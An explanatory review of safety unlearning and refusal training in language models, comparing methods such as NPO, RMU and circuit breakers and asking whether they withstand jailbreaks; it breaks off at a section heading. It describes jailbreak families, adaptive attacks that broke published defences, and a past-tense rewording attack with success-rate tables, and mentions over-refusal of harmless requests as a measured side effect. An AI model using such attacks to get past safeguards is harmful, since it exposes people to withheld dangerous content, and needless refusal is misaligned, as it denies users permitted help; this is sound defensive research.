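# Whether safety unlearning in language models generalises across jailbreak attacks

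## What would it mean for safety unlearning to generalise?

Safety unlearning is training that lowers a language model's ability to produce harmful answers, however the request is worded. Refusal training, the more common protection, teaches a model to recognise harmful requests and decline them. Both have to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs or changes to output sampling that get a safety-trained model to give answers it was trained to withhold. Supporters of unlearning hope that a model that lacks the answer will resist even jailbreaks that nobody foresaw. This is hard to test, partly because "it generalises" can mean at least four things.

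### How harmful knowledge gets into a chat model

A chat model begins as a base model. During pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. For a language model, most of these examples are text from the internet. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that removing all dangerous material at this scale is nearly impossible, so the training data includes instructions for crimes alongside recipes and case law.

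A fact in a trained model can't be deleted like a file. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that facts are spread across many weights and entangled with each other, so changing one can disturb unrelated ones. Filtering the data before pre-training avoids this problem, with encouraging results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters that stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. But filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

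Refusal training comes later, in post-training, where developers turn the base model into an assistant. One form works by imitation: the model learns to reproduce refusals that someone has written for harmful requests. The other form, preference learning, gives the model a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request and shifts probability from the harmful answer to the refusal. Neither sets out to delete anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a behavioural "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. (The border with unlearning is a bit blurry, since preference learning with certain settings pushes harmful answers down about as hard as methods that go by the name of unlearning.)

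### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a successful jailbreak. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt $P$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and submits $T(P)$. The model returns $R = M(T(P))$, and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge decides that $R$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge compares the reply with the original prompt because the transformation may have changed it beyond recognition.

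Attacks fall into families, groups that share a technique:

- In role-play templates, a person writes a fixed scenario in which a harmful answer would be in character, and inserts the request into it.
- Optimised suffixes are strings of text, often meaningless to a reader, that a search algorithm finds and appends to the request.
- In rewriting attacks, another language model rephrases the request, usually over several attempts.
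- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation and build up context gradually.
- Encoding and language attacks put the request into a form that the model can read but that safety training seldom covered.

Another group of attacks leaves the request unchanged and interferes with the output, by changing the sampling settings or fixing the opening words of the reply. Researchers disagree about whether to include these attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude those that fix the opening words, and *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, excludes sampling attacks because they do not fit a dataset of prompts. Both kinds have the same outcome for the defender as attacks that change the request, so a test that omits them is incomplete.

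Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, as any user of a chat service does. With white-box access, they also have its weights and internal states, and can compute how a small change in the prompt would affect the reply. Many suffix searches need white-box access, while most role-play templates and rewriting attacks need only black-box access.

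An early explanation of why refusal training misses so many jailbreaks still holds up well. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of the time, and proposed two causes. The first is a conflict of objectives. Training also rewards a model for following instructions, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second is what the paper calls mismatched generalisation. Pre-training is much broader than safety training, so a model acquires abilities, such as reading an unusual encoding, in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. On this account, the defender would have to extend refusals to everything the model can do.

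### The case for suppressing the answer

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eraser* that as long as a model retains harmful knowledge, better attacks will keep drawing it out, leaving the defender stuck in an "endless cat-and-mouse game". If the knowledge is removed, disguising a harmful request should no longer help the attacker.

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) observes that jailbreak prompts vary enormously but mostly draw out similar answers, which makes generalisation look feasible. Asking for the same forbidden instructions through a role-play, a suffix or a paraphrase mostly produces much the same list of steps. A defender who works on answers may therefore have a fairly compact set to cover, rather than the open-ended set of possible prompts.

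To support this, they plotted the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in two dimensions. Plain harmful questions formed a cluster. The same questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts formed new clusters away from it, which would explain why a model that has learned to refuse the plain versions misses the wrapped ones. But harmful answers grouped together, apart from harmless ones, even when the questions behind them had little in common.

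Zhang and colleagues fed in the answers with the question left blank, so the clusters in the plot show only that the model represents harmful answers similarly as texts. The argument also needs the model to arrive at those answers by the same internal route when different jailbreaks prompt it, which the plot does not show. This matters because unlearning typically lowers $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a harmful answer $y$ given a plain question $x$, while an attacker cares about $P(y \mid T(x))$, the probability of the same answer given a disguised question. Lowering the first may well lower the second, but the definition does not guarantee it. Lu and colleagues evidently worried about this, since they attached random strings to the questions during training to imitate disguises. Zhang and colleagues used no jailbreak prompts in training, which makes theirs the cleaner test. In *JPU*,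 Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue that the worry is justified, reporting that varied jailbreaks get around unlearning through parts of the network that it left alone.

How much answers converge depends on the request. Instructions for building a particular device have a limited number of sensible versions, but a persuasive article denying a historical atrocity can be made up in countless ways, with no common core. Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning struggled with requests of this second kind. The convergence argument is therefore strongest for instructions and weak for propaganda, and an average over a mixed set of questions will hide the difference.

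### What the studies measure

An unlearning study needs two sets of training data. The forget set holds harmful questions with the answers the model should lose. The retain set holds harmless examples that preserve its other abilities. Without a retain set, unlearning damages those abilities too. In one test by Lu and colleagues, a model that had unlearned harmful instructions could no longer list the everyday uses of a common fertiliser ingredient mentioned in those instructions.

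The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge marks as producing a harmful answer. Judges vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5%, while Lu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 2 as a success. For one of their attacks, Lu and colleagues also kept the worst of five replies, so a single attempt there covers five replies. ASRs from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper judged replies and counted attempts.

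Damaging a model is also an easy way to lower its ASR. Lu and colleagues found that unlearning random data produced a good defence but worsened general performance. A subtler kind of damage is over-refusal, when a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Zhang and colleagues checked for it with 250 such requests from a test called XSTest. An ASR is of little use without figures for over-refusal and general ability.

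### Four claims behind one word

Suppose a developer decides that its model must never explain how to fold paper animals. The forget set contains instructions for the crane and fifty other animals, but nothing about the frog. After unlearning, the model no longer explains the crane to anyone who asks plainly. Here are four tests that someone might run next, each for a different claim:

1. Held-out questions: the tester asks plainly for the frog.
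2. Held-out attacks: the tester asks for the crane inside a role-play template, when training included no role-play.
3. Adaptive attacks: the tester attacks this particular model, studies how it was defended, and keeps revising the attack until the folds come out or the budget runs out.
4. Altered weights: the tester downloads the model, trains it a little further on the history of stationery, and asks for the crane.

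A study that ran only the frog test and got a refusal could truthfully report that its method generalises to unseen requests, but it would have no evidence about role-play, let alone about attacks by someone with a copy of the weights. A model might also withstand every role-play about cranes but still explain the frog.

Tests of whether unlearning generalises to new questions vary in strength. Lu and colleagues took 139 topics from their training questions and phrased each in three new ways, so their test covered only topics the model had already been trained on. Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger test. They split 200 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set, into 100 for training and 100 for testing, then ran jailbreaks on both halves. Their design covers held-out questions, held-out attacks and the two combined. Both studies used open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters,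 so neither is direct evidence about frontier systems.

Whether an attack counts as held out depends on how one groups attacks into families. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also has seven families, but sorts attacks by how the prompt gets past the safeguards, such as by impersonation, persuasion or obfuscation. A role-play scene written by another model could be new under one scheme and familiar under the other. It also isn't obvious whether a combination of two familiar attacks counts as familiar or new. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

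The term "adaptive" causes the most confusion. Zhang and colleagues apply it to three published algorithms that refine their prompts using the target model's gradients or replies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use a stricter definition, which requires an attacker to change strategy to counter the defence's design and to devote substantial resources to doing so. An off-the-shelf suffix search does not meet that standard, even when it runs on the defended model. With attacks that met it, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They reached an ASR above 90% against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported figures near zero. One of the 12 was Circuit Breakers, which Zhang and colleagues class as an unlearning method.

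An attacker with white-box access can read a model's weights to write a better prompt without changing them. Changing the weights is a stronger power, and Xu and colleagues exclude it from their definition of the threat. That exclusion is reasonable for a model that people reach only through a chat service, but not for one whose weights are public, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall such a model after release. Łucki and colleagues use a standard that covers this case. They consider unlearning to have failed if there is even one way to recover substantial hazardous knowledge, either with the weights untouched or after further training on data that has almost nothing to do with that knowledge. Recovery after training on unrelated data shows that the knowledge was still in the model, whereas relevant data could have taught it again.

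Only some of these claims imply others. A model that withstands a strong adaptive attacker would also pass the held-out attack test on the same questions, because such an attacker can try fixed templates too, such as an old role-play prompt. But passing tests on fixed templates, however many, does not show that a model would withstand an adaptive attacker. Resistance to every kind of prompt also implies nothing about how the model will behave after further training. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists generalisation to other wordings, robustness to attack and robustness to relearning as separate things to evaluate, though the attacks in question come from privacy research.

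### Exact unlearning, a stricter standard

Research on unlearning began with privacy, where the aim was to honour a person's request for deletion. That field has a much stricter idea of success. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget, $A(D)$ the model that training on $D$ produces, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Shankar and colleagues state the condition for exact unlearning as

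$$\Pr(A(D \setminus D_f)) = \Pr(U(D, D_f, A(D)))$$

Training involves chance, so the condition requires the distribution of unlearned models to be indistinguishable from the distribution of models retrained from scratch without the data. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves this for large language models. Most safety papers instead measure how often a model gives harmful answers to a finite list of prompts, and a model could pass this test with all of its knowledge intact.

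The standard barely applies to much of this work. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both took the answers in their forget sets from other, uncensored models. Those texts were never in the original training data, so retraining without them would produce the same model. These researchers want to remove a broad ability, and the forget set is only a sample of it.

Exact unlearning would not guarantee safety either, even if someone achieved it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that generative models produce things that were not in their training data. Even with every copyrighted picture of Spiderman removed, a model may still be able to draw something very like him. Barez and colleagues make the same point about dangerous knowledge, which a model may be able to piece together from harmless chemistry or ordinary programming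 that nobody would want it to lose.

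## How do the main unlearning methods change a model?

Retraining a large model without its harmful data costs too much, so practical methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. Most of them minimise a loss, a number that training drives down, of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget term falls as the model gets worse at producing the harmful answers in the forget set. The retain term rises if the model gets worse on the harmless examples in the retain set, or if its behaviour on them drifts from the original. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. At each step, training computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the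 weights a short way in the opposite direction.

Making a model worse at something is easy, but the process has no natural stopping point, because a model that predicts a text badly can always predict it worse. Unlearning methods differ mainly in what they change in the model and what stops the change.

### Gradient ascent and Eraser

A model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ a probability $P_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the ones before. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability. Gradient ascent runs the same process backwards, by minimising

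$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set $D_f$. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can fall forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". In a toy classifier, they showed that the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted label. Every further step then moves the weights about as far as before, for no benefit, and the damage spreads to everything else those weights do.

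They also saw this in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model. They trained it on biographies of 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they tried to make it forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. Stopping early would help, but the best step to stop at varied from case to case with no visible pattern.

Eraser, the method of Lu and colleagues, puts a floor under the ascent:

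$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ \gamma + \mathcal{L}_f) + \mathcal{L}_h + \mathcal{L}_r$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the gradient-ascent loss, which is always negative and is computed with random strings around each question. While it is above $-\gamma$, the first term is positive and training keeps making the harmful answers less likely. Once it drops below $-\gamma$, the first term is zero and no longer affects training, while the other two terms still apply and repair some of the damage.

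Both terms protect the original model's behaviour by penalising the new model for predicting the next token differently, but they use different texts. For $\mathcal{L}_h$, Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to pick out the entities in each harmful answer, such as chemicals and tools, and generated harmless questions about them from ten templates. For $\mathcal{L}_r$, they collected the original model's refusals of the harmful questions.

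Lu and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$. Their printed formula for $\mathcal{L}_f$ sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which would put almost any paragraph past the threshold before training began. The threshold makes more sense as an average per token. It then corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so the forgetting is fairly gentle. At $\gamma = 3$, the one role-play template they used for this test stopped working altogether, but general ability recovered fully only at $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$.

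Unlearning random text without the protective terms also cut that template's attack success rate (ASR), from 19.6% to 5.4%, apparently by damaging the model. With those terms added back, the ASR was 19.0%, compared with 0.6% when Eraser unlearned real harmful answers. Eraser's defence therefore probably came from the content it unlearned.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues wanted a loss that eases off by itself. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting state, the reference model, whose probabilities are $P_{\text{ref}}$:

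$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive setting that the trainer chooses. As the harmful answer becomes less likely, the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. The gradient shows how this works:

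$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\,2\,\sigma(\beta r)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad r = \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight. At the start, the two models assign the answer the same probability, so $r = 0$ and $\sigma(\beta r) = 0.5$. The factor of 2 makes the full weight 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ turns negative and the weight shrinks. The table gives $\sigma(\beta r)$ for two settings of $\beta$.

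| How many times less likely the answer has become | Weight at $\beta = 1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.28 |
| $10^{20}$ | about $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 |

After a 10,000-fold drop in its probability, an example has almost no effect on training at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it keeps more than half its original weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, which is 1/10,000 raised to the power 0.1 (about 0.398) divided by 1.398.

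The factor of 10,000 applies to the probability of the whole answer. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, it makes each token only about 4.5% less likely, and the model could still easily write something very similar. This is a reason to choose a small $\beta$ when unlearning long answers. But the drop need not be even. In one of Zhang and colleagues' models, the probability of the single word "criminal" in a harmful answer fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004, a factor of roughly 12,000.

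As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight on each example stays near 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent, with the same instability. At any fixed $\beta$, the model's parameters still drift, but far more slowly than under gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a very simple model, the parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

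NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that could make the model forget 10% of the invented authors to a meaningful degree while keeping it useful. This was a privacy-style test, and the NPO paper left adversarial prompts to future work. The derivation of NPO doesn't involve jailbreaks, so by itself it gives no reason to expect protection against them.

### Safe Unlearning

NPO lowers the probability of one answer but leaves open what the model should produce instead. Zhang and colleagues filled this gap in a method they call Safe Unlearning, which they present as a lightweight extension of NPO and not as a main contribution. It has three terms:

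$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SU}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_h + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_g$$

- $\mathcal{L}_h = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta r)\big]$ is the NPO loss without the factor $2/\beta$. It pushes down the harmful answer $y_h$.
- $\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid x)\big]$ is a refusal loss. It raises the probability of a written refusal $y_s$ to the same question.
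- $\mathcal{L}_g = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$, over the retain set, is what they call the maintaining loss. It trains the model on helpful answers to harmless questions.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ balance the terms (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to Eraser's threshold). Each of the 100 training questions had one harmful answer and one refusal, and the retain set contained 1,000 ordinary conversations.

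Zhang and colleagues removed the two extra losses one at a time. Without the refusal loss, the models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition. Without the maintaining loss, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 67.4% to 66.3%, so a developer checking only multiple-choice scores would have missed most of the damage.

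Safe Unlearning also includes a refusal loss, so it is ordinary refusal training with a suppression term added, and a refusal from the finished model does not show which of the two caused it. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by measuring perplexity on harmful answers. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A value of 2 means that each next token is about as predictable as a coin toss, and a very high value means that the model would practically never write that text. On harmful answers to questions absent from training, Mistral-7B (another open model) had a perplexity of 1.84 before any defence, 1.96 after training to imitate refusals, and about 763,000 after Safe Unlearning. Training to imitate refusals had therefore left the harmful answers almost as likely as before, at least once the model had started one.

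### Direct preference optimisation

NPO is itself a cut-down version of a standard way to train refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is a form of preference learning, with the refusal $y_s$ as the preferred answer and the harmful answer $y_h$ as the rejected one. Write $r_s$ and $r_h$ for their log-ratios against the reference model, defined like $r$ above. The loss is

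$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_s - r_h)\big)\big]$$

and deleting $r_s$ gives the NPO loss, up to the constant in front. The gradient of DPO is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_h - r_s)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_s \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_h \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, with a weight that shrinks as the gap between them grows. The appendix of the original paper reverses the two terms inside $\sigma$; *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which covers models that also read images, gives them in the correct order.

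The loss depends only on this gap. For the weight to fall to 0.01 at $\beta = 1$, the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer has to rise by a factor of about 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has to rise by a factor of about $10^{20}$. The refusal's probability can't exceed 1, so raising it can supply only part of such a gap. The rest has to come from the harmful answer's probability, which can keep falling toward zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes $\beta$ as the setting that balances reward against staying close to the reference model. In safety training, a small $\beta$ therefore allows the model to move far from its starting point, and one way it can do so is by making harmful answers extremely rare.

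Zhang and colleagues ran DPO with a large and a small $\beta$ (they do not report the values) and measured perplexity on harmful answers to held-out questions:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| Imitation of refusals | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 39.9 | 2.2 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 16.7 million | 855,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 763,000 | 589,000 |

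DPO barely suppressed harmful answers in Llama with the large $\beta$, but with the small $\beta$ it suppressed them more than Safe Unlearning did in both models. Zhang and colleagues therefore count small-$\beta$ DPO as an unlearning method. This seems right, and it means that a comparison between "refusal training" and "unlearning" can depend on the value of $\beta$ alone. The name of a method is a poor guide to how much it suppresses harmful answers, which is what matters.

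### RMU

All the losses so far act on the probabilities of outputs. Another group acts inside the network. As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it on to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) spoils these states when the text is hazardous. Łucki and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

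$M_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at one chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same state in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The double bars measure distance. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. The first term (the forget term) moves the hidden state of every token in a hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the hidden states of tokens in harmless text (from the retain set $D_r$) close to their original values. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the forget term has a lower bound, because a distance can't be negative.

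*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, along with a widely used test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A forerunner, CUT, had a more meaningful target. It compared the model's hidden states when a prompt described it as a novice in some field and as an expert, then pushed the hidden states for hazardous text in the novice direction. Li, Pan and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which reduced computation enough to use the method on a model with 34 billion parameters. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model kept its general knowledge but did much worse on introductory virology and computer security.

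Łucki and colleagues report that RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and that once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the states of all the tokens that follow. If so, RMU protects against misuse only when something in the prompt or the reply triggers the distortion, and a jailbreak that never triggers it could leave the model working normally.

The random target has also drawn criticism. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites the argument that it makes models incoherent, and shows that a target aligned with a particular concept brings out behaviour related to that concept. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction disturbs useful and hazardous features alike. Its replacement direction still consists of random signs, and the selectivity comes from a separate map of which features matter. Adaptive RMU, a variant described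 in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), scales the distance $c$ to the length of the original hidden state, so that one fixed distance does not have to suit every text.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, set out to avoid both the random vector and the tuning of $c$. Their main technique, representation rerouting, requires only that the hidden state on harmful text should stop resembling the original one. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

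$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\text{rep}_{\text{orig}} \cdot \text{rep}_{\text{cb}}}{\|\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|\text{rep}_{\text{cb}}\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\|\text{rep}_{\text{orig}} - \text{rep}_{\text{cb}}\big\|_2$$

Here $\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}$ is the hidden state in the original model and $\text{rep}_{\text{cb}}$ is the state in the model under training. $\mathcal{L}_s$ applies to harmful text and $\mathcal{L}_r$ to the retain set. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so training stops moving the two states apart once they are at right angles. Without ReLU, training would continue until they pointed in opposite directions.

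The balance between the two losses changes during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

so the method begins with almost pure disruption and ends with equal weight on disruption and preservation. Zou and colleagues left the original weights frozen and trained small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, with the loss applied at layers 10 and 20.

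The training text matters as much as the loss function. A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that the method is supposed to break. To produce those states, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful replies. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals. In their ablations, training with RMU's fixed random target failed to converge, while the cosine loss was the most stable of the options they tried.

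They then fed the modified Llama-3-8B the opening words of a harmful reply and compared its hidden states with the original model's. The two diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the modified model had generated any tokens. So the circuit breaker responds to harmful text as the model reads it, including text supplied by an attacker. The model then usually produces nonsense, which Zhang and colleagues saw more often with circuit breakers than with Safe Unlearning. Zou and colleagues suggest that a separate detector could monitor for the change in hidden states and display a proper refusal.

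Zou and colleagues argue that the method needs no examples of attacks, because the internal representation behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack produced it. This is an empirical claim that applies the convergence argument to the network's internals. Schwinn (2024) challenged it early on in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, using a white-box attack that optimises the numerical inputs directly and broke the published models every time.

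### Constrained Knowledge Unlearning

*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) returns to gradient ascent but without the retain loss. Its method, CKU, instead protects useful abilities by keeping most weights fixed.

It works on the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token's hidden state separately, where earlier research places much of a model's factual knowledge. For a matrix $W$ of weights in such a layer, CKU computes

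$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big|\,W \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|$$

$D$ is Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with good answers, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the ordinary prediction loss on those answers. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each weight by its own gradient. The product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero, so a high score marks a weight that ordinary answers depend on. The paper describes this as scoring "neurons", but the formula scores single weights.

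CKU ranks the weights in each layer, takes the top 80% and sets their gradients to zero throughout unlearning. The remaining 20% undergo gradient ascent on harmful answers, with a cap like Eraser's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ \lambda + \mathcal{L}_f), \qquad \lambda = 1.5$$

The method stops pushing $\mathcal{L}_f$ down once its average drops below $-1.5$. Settings of $\lambda$ below 1 affected neither safety nor general ability. This fits the per-token reading of the threshold, since harmful answers from another model may start out that unlikely. Li, Shi and colleagues also tried training only a few layers at a time, and kept most general ability when they unlearned only in MLP layers 8 to 12.

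It is less clear how much the scoring contributes. When Li, Shi and colleagues froze weights at random instead, average accuracy on general tests was 57.42%, against 57.85% with scoring, and the ASR of a simplified suffix attack was 2.16%, against 1.20%. The paper calls the loss of ability considerable, but these differences are small, and most of the benefit may come from freezing so much of the layer. They also chose the 80% figure because it gave the lowest ASR for that same suffix attack, which is one of the four they later report, so their result on it is slightly too favourable as evidence about unseen attacks.

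Another limitation of CKU is that its score measures only a weight's usefulness, so weights that serve both ordinary and harmful answers stay frozen. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful content may survive in the part they protect. Wang, Jian and colleagues start from the same concern, and their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning, looks for the units that successful jailbreaks use.

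## How far does refusal training carry over to reworded requests?

Refusal training can cover only a few wordings of each harmful request, so the model has to generalise to the rest. It often refuses ordinary paraphrases, but it still answers some rewordings that look trivial to a person.

### The past-tense study

The best-known rewording changes little more than the grammar. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked models how people did something harmful in the past, instead of asking for it directly. In the example of the developer who bans paper animals, "Explain how to fold a crane" would become "How did people fold cranes?"

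They took 100 harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark covering ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request up to 20 times, and the attack succeeded if any of the 20 attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-4 was the main judge. They also checked its verdicts with a set of simple rules and with Llama-3 70B, which they told to count an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific details. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

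| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 59 | 74 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 39 | 82 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 42 | 83 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 94 | 98 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 45 | 84 | 50 |
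| o1-preview | 2 | 56 | 78 | 50 |

These rates are historical, since the models date from 2024. Allowing 20 attempts helps the attacker, but a single past-tense attempt still worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. Llama-3 8B resisted the attack best, perhaps partly because it ran with a system prompt that stressed safety. R2D2 resisted it least under the main judge, even though its developers had trained it against optimised suffixes.

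The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where the wording itself tends to show that the request is harmful, and on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. It was therefore best at eliciting general know-how, which is also where the case for unlearning is strongest.

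Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the future tense worked less well. Safety training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat history as more harmless. But the rewriting changed more than the tense. It also turned commands into questions about what other people do, and this may account for much of the jump from 1% to 61% on GPT-4o in the future tense. A present-tense control ("How do people fold cranes?") would have separated the two effects, but the study doesn't include one. (The appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the future-tense heading, presumably by mistake, since the results differ so much.)

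### What it cost to close the gap

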